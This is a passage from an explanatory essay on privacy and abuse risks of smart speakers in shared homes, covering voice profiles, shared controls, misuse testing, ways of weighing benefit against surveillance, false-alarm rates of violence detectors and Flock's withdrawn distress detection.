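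Separate voice profiles could protect people better if they kept each person's history private from the account holder. Profiles that the account holder can open may even make monitoring easier, since an employer could go straight to a nanny's requests instead of searching through the family's. Recognising who is speaking also requires a voiceprint, and a false match could put a woman's request in her partner's history. Anonymising voices conflicts with profiles because it removes the differences that tell residents apart. A smart speaker could match the voice locally and then send the company a disguised version, but it would need enough computing power for both.

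A guest mode could answer requests without storing them. This would prevent a host from reading a visitor's requests later, though the company would still process her words. The visitor could not set a reminder for the next day, and parents might not be able to see who had ordered something. He et al. suggest that guest modes should also be able to turn off AI analysis, and that workers should be able to check which mode is on even if they cannot change it.

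### Controls that all residents share

The same researchers want people who do not run the account to be able to see the data a device has collected about them, ask for that data to be deleted and choose how long it is kept. This would give a nanny some control without giving her the employer's password. But the device would have to identify which recordings were hers, and showing her a conversation she took part in would also reveal what other people said.

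One option is to let any resident reduce what the device collects but require everyone's agreement to increase it. The woman could turn off Drop In alone, and her partner could not turn it back on without her agreement, as he could if all residents had equal control. The household would lose functions whenever people disagreed. A teenager could disable an alert that his grandmother relies on, and an abuser could mute the speaker his partner would use to call for help. Emergency calls would therefore need a separate control, such as a physical button.

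Some employers ask childcare workers to check what children say to the smart speaker. He et al. propose flagging only worrying patterns instead of showing the worker every transcript. That would give the child more privacy, but the worker could be blamed if the system missed a worrying remark.

### Alerts that reach the wrong person

Telling people about surveillance can put them in danger. One survivor whom Stephenson and colleagues interviewed turned off the home alarm's notifications before leaving, which made it harder for her partner to notice that she had gone. Notifications that nobody could disable could have given her away.

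This is compatible with the case for indicators that nobody can disable, because the two send information to different people. A light or tone shows the people in the room that a device is recording them, while a notification on the partner's phone shows him what they are doing. Designers could make the indicator hard to switch off and let the person at home silence the notification. The rule is less suitable for a daughter who relies on an alert that her father has gone out at night.

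Access logs are harder to make safe, because a log that shows the woman what her partner opened may also show him that she checked. An alert sent only to her is safer, unless he also reads her messages. If she has to look up the log herself, he must not be able to see that she did.

On the same day each month, a company could instead send every resident a list of the people with access. The list would not reveal that anyone had asked for it. But it would come too late for someone in immediate danger, and an abuser could learn from it that his partner had given a friend access.

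### Leaving a shared account

To leave safely, the woman would need to remove her name, cancel her partner's access to her calendar, delete her voiceprint and save a private copy of any evidence before her requests disappear. Even if the company doesn't email him about the change, he will notice that her requests have stopped if he reads the history every night. She may therefore need to prepare everything first and make the change only when she has somewhere safe to go.

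If an abuser holds the account and has moved out, the survivor needs to take over the devices, and the company needs proof that she is entitled to them. A court can sometimes help. Stephenson and colleagues describe a case in which an abuser had changed the code on a smart thermostat. The judge asked for the code at a restraining order hearing, and the survivor could then reset the thermostat. A company could accept a restraining order as proof that a resident should control the devices, but someone who is afraid to go to court would still have no remedy.

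### Testing for misuse before release

Ordinary security testing often focuses on break-ins by strangers, but an abusive partner may already have the password, the phone that set up the speaker and a key to the house. Stephenson and colleagues cite work by Slupska and Tanczer showing how threat modelling, a method for working out how someone could attack a system, can reveal ways home devices could be used for abuse.

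A company could give testers the roles of people in a household and have them try tasks such as these:

- A resident without the password tries to find out who can read the history or listen through the speaker.
- A former partner who has moved out tries to connect with his old phone, his old login and any shared group of accounts.
- A resident removes someone's access, while the tester playing that person notes every email or missing function that gives it away.
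- A cleaner in the next room tries to tell whether somebody is listening.
- A caller pretending to be a victim asks customer support to transfer another person's device.

If the former partner can still connect, the company has found a fault it can fix before the product goes on sale. The test takes time, and the fix may make legitimate sharing less convenient. Employees acting out a script will miss things, since they are not afraid of each other and have not spent years learning each other's habits. Advocates who work with survivors could help write the tasks, and the company would need to repeat the tests after major updates.

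### Protections compared by observer

The table assumes that each protection works as intended. Some of the protections for people in the home are proposals, not features that companies offer.

| Protection | Company | Police with a warrant | Account holder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware mute | Receives nothing | Find no recordings from that time | Cannot listen, but can unmute the speaker if present | No voice control, including calls for help |
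| On-device transcription | Gets the words but not the voice | Can get stored text | Can read the history | Possibly more errors |
| Fully on-device processing | Need not receive the request | Have to search the device | Can read any history on the device | Better hardware or simpler answers |
| Local filter | Does not get blocked phrases | Cannot get blocked phrases from the company | Can change or remove the filter | Delay and lost requests |
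| Automatic deletion | Keeps recordings for less time | Find only recent recordings | Can read them until deletion, and chooses the period | Lost history and evidence |
| Speaker anonymisation | Gets the words in another voice | May still identify the speaker | Can read the words | Computing power, delay and errors |
| Private profiles | Gets the words and perhaps a voiceprint | Can get both | Cannot read other people's requests | Mistakes about who spoke |
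| Guest mode without storage | Processes the request but does not keep it | Find no stored request | Has nothing to read later | No reminders or personal features |
| Visible indicators | Receives the same data | Can get the same data | Finds it harder to listen secretly | Distraction |
| Shared controls | Receives less if a resident limits collection | Find less if a resident limits collection | Cannot overrule everyone else | Disputes and disabled functions |
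| Safe exit from an account | Deletes the leaver's data | Find less after deletion | Loses access to the leaver's data | Lost shared functions, and a risk that the account holder notices |

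## How designers should weigh benefit against surveillance

Private voice profiles would stop the woman's partner from reading about her clinic, but they could also stop a daughter from noticing that her father has asked three times in one morning whether he has taken his tablets. Engineers can measure how often a profile confuses two voices, but they can't measure whether the woman's safety matters more than the daughter's peace of mind.

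Designers can approach such choices in four main ways. They can add up the expected benefits and harms, ask whether the surveillance is proportionate to its purpose, give priority to the people it harms most, or refuse to build the feature.

### Adding up benefits and harms

A designer can calculate a feature's total expected benefit by estimating how it would help or harm each person, multiplying each effect by its probability and adding the results. The best argument for this method is that it counts everyone, including people who would suffer if the feature did not exist. A man who cannot reach his light switch loses something when a company decides not to sell a speaker that could help him, although he will probably never complain. The method also makes designers write down their assumptions, so others can challenge them.

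But a good average can hide serious losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a speaker gives every home a benefit worth 10 points. The expected harm is 1 point in 95% of homes, but 20 points in the other 5%, where somebody uses the speaker to control a partner. A second design leaves out remote listening, which lowers the benefit to 9 points in every home but cuts the expected harm in the 5% from 20 points to 5.

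| | Net result in 95% of homes | Net result in 5% of homes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With remote listening | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 8.05 |
| Without remote listening | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 7.8 |

A company that looked only at the average would choose the first design, which leaves one home in twenty worse off than it would be with no speaker. The second design leaves every home better off, and its average is only a quarter of a point lower.

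The table also treats each home as one person. In the 5% of homes, a husband may get the whole benefit of 10 while his wife bears the whole harm of 20, so the net loss of 10 describes neither of them. The word "trade-off" hides this too, because it suggests that whoever gives up the privacy also gets the convenience.

Although economists sometimes reply that a change is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, in practice the losers get little. Bystanders get a few dollars each from the Google Assistant settlement, and a husband who reads his wife's history doesn't compensate her.

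Companies also know much more about benefits than about harms. They can count sales and requests, but a woman who is afraid of her partner has good reason not to tell a company how he uses its speaker. The harm of 20 is the number in the example that a real company is least likely to have.

It is also unclear whether all the effects belong on one scale. Wong, Valdez and colleagues (2023), in *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance*, showed 14 users of smart home technology a workbook of imagined scenarios about cameras, involving parents and children, landlords and tenants, and residents and domestic workers. Besides privacy, participants talked about autonomy, physical safety, property rights, trust and fairness. The study was small and did not cover speakers, but it suggests that a designer who reduces the harms of surveillance to a single privacy score may leave out much of what people object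 to.

A careful designer who adds up benefits and harms could include all these effects, which would prevent many bad decisions. But even if every number in the table were correct, this method would still choose the first design.

### Testing whether surveillance is proportionate

Designers can borrow the proportionality test that human rights courts often use when a government interferes with privacy. A designer would ask whether the surveillance has a legitimate purpose, whether it is necessary for that purpose or something less intrusive would work, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion.

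Suppose a company wants to keep a nanny's recordings so that its assistant will understand her accent better. The purpose is legitimate, and recordings of people with her accent would help. But the company could pay other people with the same accent to record themselves, perhaps in their own kitchens so that the background noise is realistic. If that worked, the company would not need to keep the nanny's recordings or weigh her privacy against the benefit of a better assistant.

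The test's main advantage over adding up benefits and harms is that it can rule out a needless intrusion even when the product as a whole does more good than harm.

However, the result depends on how the designer describes the purpose. "Improving the assistant" could justify keeping almost any recording, while "recognising this accent" justifies far fewer. Testing features separately can also miss their combined effect. An alert when a father gets up, another when he takes his tablets and a third when he goes out may each be reasonable, but together they give his daughter a record of his day. Even if a feature passes the earlier steps, the designer still has to weigh its benefit against the intrusion, with no rule for doing so.

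### Putting the people worst affected first

In the computer science doctoral dissertation *Technology and Power*, Owens (2025) argues that technology often amplifies existing imbalances of power, and that researchers should focus on the needs of the most vulnerable. People in power already get plenty of attention for their concerns. With smart speakers, the account holder gets this attention, because they choose the product, write the reviews and phone customer support.

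Owens gives the example of a protester whom police have wrongly arrested. A judge offers release without bail if the protester installs a tracking app, and the protester, who is short of money, signs a consent form. A live-in nanny who accepts her employer's speaker because she needs the job is under similar pressure, though the consequences of refusing are less serious than jail. A designer who puts her first would ask what would happen to her if she refused, rather than rely on her consent.

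Designers can give the people worst affected more or less priority. In the invented example, a designer who counted losses at one and a half times their size would rate the two designs equally, and one who gave losses more weight would prefer the design without remote listening. But losses would have to count for about 17 times their size before the first design became worse than no speaker. When a redesign gives up little benefit, even a modest priority for the worst affected is enough to justify it.

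A strict version, which rejects anything that makes the worst-off person worse off, is much harder to defend. It would let a slight risk to one person outweigh a great benefit to thousands. Vulnerable people's interests can also conflict. A disabled man with a faint voice needs a sensitive microphone, but it will also pick up more of his migrant carer's phone calls. Both are vulnerable, so the designer can't decide between them on that basis alone. She could keep the microphone sensitive and have the speaker store nothing from the carer, but only if it can tell the two apart.

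### Refusing to build a feature

A designer might refuse to build a feature because no setting would make it safe, or because people couldn't get rid of it once it was widespread. Refusing early does little harm, since nobody depends on the feature yet. It also protects people who would never find the right setting.

"A less careful company may build it anyway" is a weak excuse for a company with hundreds of millions of users to build a feature. It is sometimes true, but a smaller competitor could not put the feature in nearly as many homes. A stronger objection to refusing is that it takes the choice away from people who would benefit, including vulnerable people who understand the risk and want to accept it. For example, a woman who has survived an attack might want a device in her bedroom that listens for another one.

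### Speakers that would detect partner violence

Several researchers have proposed using smart speakers to detect partner violence, which often happens at home, where public cameras cannot see it. Many homes already have a speaker in the living room or kitchen, and some have one in the bedroom. A victim may be unable to reach a phone or speak freely.

In 2018, Shah and colleagues at the University of Missouri described a system that would record a home continuously and notify the emergency services if it heard screaming, gunshots, explosions, breaking glass or sirens. Their best model classified 89% of sounds correctly. *Domestic Violence Detection Using Smart Microphones* (Muraleedharan and Garcia-Constantino, 2022) describes a model with 83% accuracy loaded onto a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The system emailed relatives, friends or volunteers instead of calling the police. *Feasibility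 on Detecting Door Slamming towards Monitoring Early Signs of Domestic Violence* (Morgan, Kayan and Perera, 2022) describes a model trained to recognise slammed doors. The researchers hoped that devices in the doors of social housing could help social workers and police notice violence early. Their system would monitor tenants who may have little choice about where they live.

Zenor's *If You See Something, Say Something*, a 2021 law review article, makes the fullest legal case for reporting. Zenor argues that people expect anyone who notices obvious distress to respond, and may come to expect the same of a device that can hear it. A device would not panic, and it might detect abuse that a victim or her family denied. But Zenor wants companies to tell customers about any reporting, suggests making it opt-in, and would prefer the device to warn a possible victim before contacting anyone else.

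The article begins with a 2017 case from New Mexico that newspapers presented as Alexa saving a woman's life. A man was threatening his girlfriend with a gun when emergency dispatchers phoned the house. He saw the number, assaulted her and held her hostage until police took him into custody. According to early reports, Alexa called for help after he asked his girlfriend whether she had phoned the police. Police recordings suggest that she had told Alexa to call, while Amazon denied that Alexa could have made the call. Either way, Alexa did not detect the violence on its own. The case is better evidence of the danger a victim can face when an abuser discovers that someone has called for help.

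*Should we embrace “Big Sister”?* (Sparrow, Andrejevic and Harris, 2023) is the most thorough assessment of these proposals. It lists what a speaker might try to detect, roughly from least to most speculative.

| What the speaker would detect | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A spoken call for help | Phone the emergency services or a chosen contact |
| Sounds of an assault | Call the police |
| Spoken threats | Call the police, or save a recording for the victim |
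| Emotional abuse | Give the victim information about support |
| Controlling behaviour | Warn the victim or alert social services |
| Risk factors such as heavy drinking or money trouble | Warn the victim or suggest treatment to the possible abuser |
| Unknown patterns that precede violence | Tell the victim that her risk has risen |

Some speakers can already do the first. The later ones would need much more surveillance. A speaker that listens for screams could discard each clip after a few seconds, but one that looks for controlling behaviour would have to analyse months of conversation.

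### Who would control it and who would pay

Sparrow and colleagues point out that men tend to buy and set up a household's smart speakers, and that a controlling man is even less likely to let his partner manage the settings. The women who most need assault detection would therefore benefit least from it. They suggest that a manufacturer could make detection impossible to switch off, or let each resident change her own settings without anyone else seeing them. The first option would protect a woman whose partner would otherwise disable detection, unless he unplugged the speaker, but it would also impose constant monitoring on every other home.

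Police are another source of risk. Their arrival can increase the danger to a victim, and some First Nations women in Australia have good reason to see them as a threat. Police there have also mistaken victims for perpetrators, more often when the victim was a First Nations woman, came from a cultural or linguistic minority or had a disability. An alert might lead child protection services to remove children, which already happens more often to First Nations and disabled mothers. Zenor adds that American officers who enter a home because of an alert can use any drugs they see as evidence, so a false alarm could lead to a drug prosecution.

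Once a detector exists, people may also expect women to use it. If a woman declines and her partner attacks her, relatives or officials may ask why she did not do more to protect herself. Sparrow and colleagues reject that reasoning because the attacker is responsible, but they expect some people to blame her anyway. They also worry that governments would treat the device as a substitute for refuges and other support, although an alert does not give a woman somewhere else to live.

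Finally, the microphones would have to analyse household sound all the time, and marketers, employers and police might find other uses for the data, though this is a prediction. Abusers' use of smart speakers is already documented, and an abuser with access to the account could use a more powerful speaker to watch his partner.

Defenders can answer some of these objections. A call to the police carries the same risks for minorities whoever makes it. Governments could limit what companies do with the data and also pay for refuges. Since abusers already use these speakers, it may be better if the speakers can also help victims. These replies would be more convincing if a company put such safeguards in place before releasing a detector. They also do little for a woman whose partner controls the settings.

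Some less intrusive tools would leave the victim in charge. She could set up an innocent-sounding phrase that makes the speaker phone a friend, which would need no analysis of anyone else's conversation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration*, explore software that would detect when a partner gets into a victim's phone, with the analysis done on the phone itself. The software would not detect a physical assault, and an abuser might find it, but it could provide some of the proof that survivors often lack.

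### Why most alerts could be false

Like software that listens for rare illnesses, even an accurate violence detector could raise mostly false alerts. Suppose one monitors homes for a total of one million home-days, where a home-day is one home for one day. An assault happens on one home-day in 2,000, so there are 500. The detector catches 90% of them and raises 450 true alerts. It also raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other 999,500 days, which makes about 5,000. The share of alerts that are real is:

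$$\frac{450}{450+4{,}998}\approx 8\%$$

About eleven of every twelve alerts would be false, and the detector would still miss 50 assaults. If police visited after every alert, they would go to about 5,000 homes where no assault had happened. They might also start taking the alerts less seriously, including the real ones.

The rates are hypothetical, and 0.5% a day is harder to achieve than it looks. A detector that judges sound in two-second clips makes 43,200 decisions a day, so to meet that rate it could raise a false alarm on only about one clip in 8.6 million. The accuracies of 83% and 89% reported for the prototypes come from tests on sound clips, which do not measure how often a device would raise the alarm in an ordinary home.

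*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that listens for screaming and crying and alerts friends, who decide whether to contact the police. The researchers tested its detector on about 250 hours of audio that sixteen volunteers recorded during their daily lives. The recordings contained no real screams, so every alarm was false. Even after the researchers combined alarms that came close together, the detector produced about one false alarm every three hours among volunteers with more than ten hours of recordings.

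At that rate, a speaker active for 12 hours a day would raise four false alarms in that time, 800 times the rate in the hypothetical example. Only about one alert in 9,000 would be real. The researchers used old technology, including phones from 2011 and 2013, so a modern detector should do much better. But it would have to distinguish a frightened scream from a happy one or one on television, which the researchers' detector could not do.

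Combining alarms can also hide an emergency. Music and television helped set off almost 1,200 alarms for one volunteer in under 14 hours, and the app reduced these to 11 by sending nothing new until an hour had passed without an alarm. If someone screamed for help during a long film that kept triggering the app, her friends might not be alerted. Background noise also made detection worse. With the false alarm rate held at 1.29% of clips, the detector caught 96% of distress sounds in clean recordings but only 51% in the noisiest ones.

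The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on who uses the detector. Suppose only people at very high risk turned it on, and an assault happened on one day in 50 in their homes. The same detector would then raise 18,000 true alerts and 4,900 false ones per million home-days, so 79% would be real. This favours a tool that people at risk choose for themselves over a function in every speaker, although a woman in such danger may be unable to turn it on.

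Errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 475 posts from a relationship advice forum, changing only the genders of the two people involved. All four were less likely to recognise partner violence when the victim was a man and the other person a woman than when the genders were reversed. The gap was four percentage points for OpenAI's model and half a point for Llama 4. The study used written posts rather than audio. It also had no expert judgments to compare the answers with, so it shows that the models were inconsistent but not which answers were right. A sound detector could have a similar weakness if its training data included few male voices. Of the 340 distress clips that Sharma and colleagues collected, 315 came from women and girls, so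 their detector had few male screams to learn from.

### Developing the system and using it

Sparrow and colleagues think their objections make a strong case against developing violence detection. Yet they argue that if somebody built a system that worked, the case for using it would be compelling. One woman turning it on would not cause governments to neglect refuges or people to blame victims, and the system might save her life. They also argue that a company whose speakers could detect an assault would have to make them call the police, because doing nothing would be like standing by while a man attacked his partner. They therefore advise opponents to object before anyone develops the system.

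This is persuasive about one woman's choice but much less so about a manufacturer's, because a company that turned on detection in ten million homes would help cause the effects that worried them. Police would have to respond to its alerts, relatives would learn to expect them, and a vast amount of household sound would become available for other uses. At the rates in the example, detection on that scale would also raise about 50,000 false alerts a day. The moral difference is therefore partly between a personal choice and mass deployment, and a company's decision to deploy detection deserves as much scrutiny as its decision to develop it.

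The argument also depends on what counts as a working system, because a system could recognise an assault without making the victim safer. Sparrow and colleagues themselves warn that a police visit can lead to more violence, and the New Mexico case shows how an abuser may react to a phone call. If false alerts and badly handled visits did more harm than the true alerts prevented, a manufacturer would have no duty to call the police automatically. To find out, it would need evidence about what happened to people after the alerts, which accuracy tests cannot provide.

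But they are probably right that a working detector would be hard to leave switched off. Zenor expects that companies might program devices to report violence to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* discusses a proposal that AI therapy apps should have to warn people whom a user seems likely to harm, as human therapists must in most American states. The blog calls the argument for this proposal legally plausible. A therapy app is quite different from a kitchen speaker, but a company that had built a violence detector would find it harder to say it could not have known about an assault.

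Sparrow and colleagues suggest that this pressure might force manufacturers to maintain a system so prone to false alarms that users stop trusting it. They think some manufacturers may oppose the technology for this reason.

### Flock's street microphones

A recent American case shows that a company can withdraw a detector after building it. Flock Safety, best known for cameras that read car number plates, also sells street microphones to police to detect gunshots. In October 2025 it began promoting Distress Detection. The Record reported that Flock advertised it with a police alert for "screaming" and promised to cover "blind spots that cameras miss". According to EFF, Flock later changed "screaming" to "distress".

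On 10 July 2026 Flock announced that it had removed distress detection. Quintrell (2026), Flock's chief product officer, explains in *How Flock's Audio Detection Works, and the Concerns We Hear Most* that the microphones analyse sound on the device in windows of about five seconds. Apart from some scheduled diagnostic samples, they save only clips that match an event such as a gunshot or a car crash. Quintrell says distress detection was a limited trial that the company withdrew after "community consultation".

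In the EFF article *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout Of Audio “Distress Detection” Of Human Voices*, Guariglia (2026) gives three reasons for opposing the feature: it threatened civil liberties, could have sent armed police to any loud exchange in the street, and would have broken eavesdropping laws in several places. He also mentions a gunshot alert in Chicago that led police to shoot at children lighting fireworks. He considers the microphones' expansion from detecting gunshots to detecting screams a clear example of function creep.

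Commercial pressure may also have played a part. Smalley reports in *Flock Safety kills acoustic system designed to detect 'human distress'* that Los Angeles police had said earlier that month that they would stop working with Flock. The police wanted better protection for the data Flock collects.

The withdrawal weakens the idea that companies cannot resist using a detector once it has been built. But Flock gave no figures for how many people the trial had helped or how many alerts were false, so it was not giving up a system that had visibly saved lives, which would be a harder test of the idea. The microphones are still in place, and Quintrell does not rule out new functions.

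Passers-by cannot consent to a police microphone on the street, but it does not belong to someone who may be abusing them. If a speaker detected violence in a home, the abuser could be the account holder. The speaker would also pick up far more private conversation, so the objections to Flock's function apply even more strongly to a detector in a bedroom.

### Questions for designers

The four approaches are more useful together. A designer can start with a feature's purpose and look for less intrusive versions, then weigh only the designs that remain, giving extra weight to the people worst affected. If no acceptable version is left, the designer should refuse to build the feature.

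A designer should seek help in weighing benefit against surveillance. Sparrow and colleagues want survivors from different backgrounds to help decide what a system detects and how it responds. Scenarios like those of Wong and colleagues could let a nanny discuss monitoring without criticising her own employer. *As Technology Evolves, so Does Domestic Violence* recommends PenzeyMoog's "Framework for Inclusive Safety", a guide to building technology that makes survivors safer.

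Here are seven questions for her to ask, applied to Alexa's Drop In calls, which connect without anyone answering.

1. What problem does the feature solve? Drop In can help a daughter reach her father when he has fallen and cannot get to the phone. "Keeping families connected" would be too vague, because it could justify listening at any time.
2. Who benefits, and who bears the risk? The father may get help sooner and his daughter worries less. His carer and his visitors may be overheard. In another home, a woman may be overheard by a former husband who still has access.
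3. How often does it help, and what happens when it goes wrong? The company should find out how often Drop In reaches somebody who could not have answered an ordinary call by voice. If this almost never happens, automatic answering adds little except risk.
4. Would something less intrusive work? The Echo could announce the caller and connect when someone says "answer". If nobody replied, it could offer to phone a neighbour with a key.
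5. Can the person with the least control notice it and refuse it safely? A tone that repeats throughout the call would be harder to miss than a single chime. Any resident should be able to turn off automatic answering, and the caller should hear the same ringing whether she has refused or gone out.
6. How might somebody use it later for another purpose? An employer could start checking on a nanny, or a husband could keep his access after moving out. Permission could expire every month unless a resident renewed it at the speaker.
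7. Who would still be worse off, and how badly? A controlling husband could force his wife to renew the permission. A father who had turned off automatic answering might lie on the floor for longer.

The last answer involves a conflict between two vulnerable people that better design cannot completely remove. The father can reduce his own risk by choosing automatic answering in advance or wearing an alarm button. The wife has fewer ways to protect herself, so the default should favour her. The designer should require someone to accept each call unless a resident has chosen automatic answering at the speaker. The designer should also refuse to build any version that can connect silently, because a daughter checking on her father has no need to hide the call.
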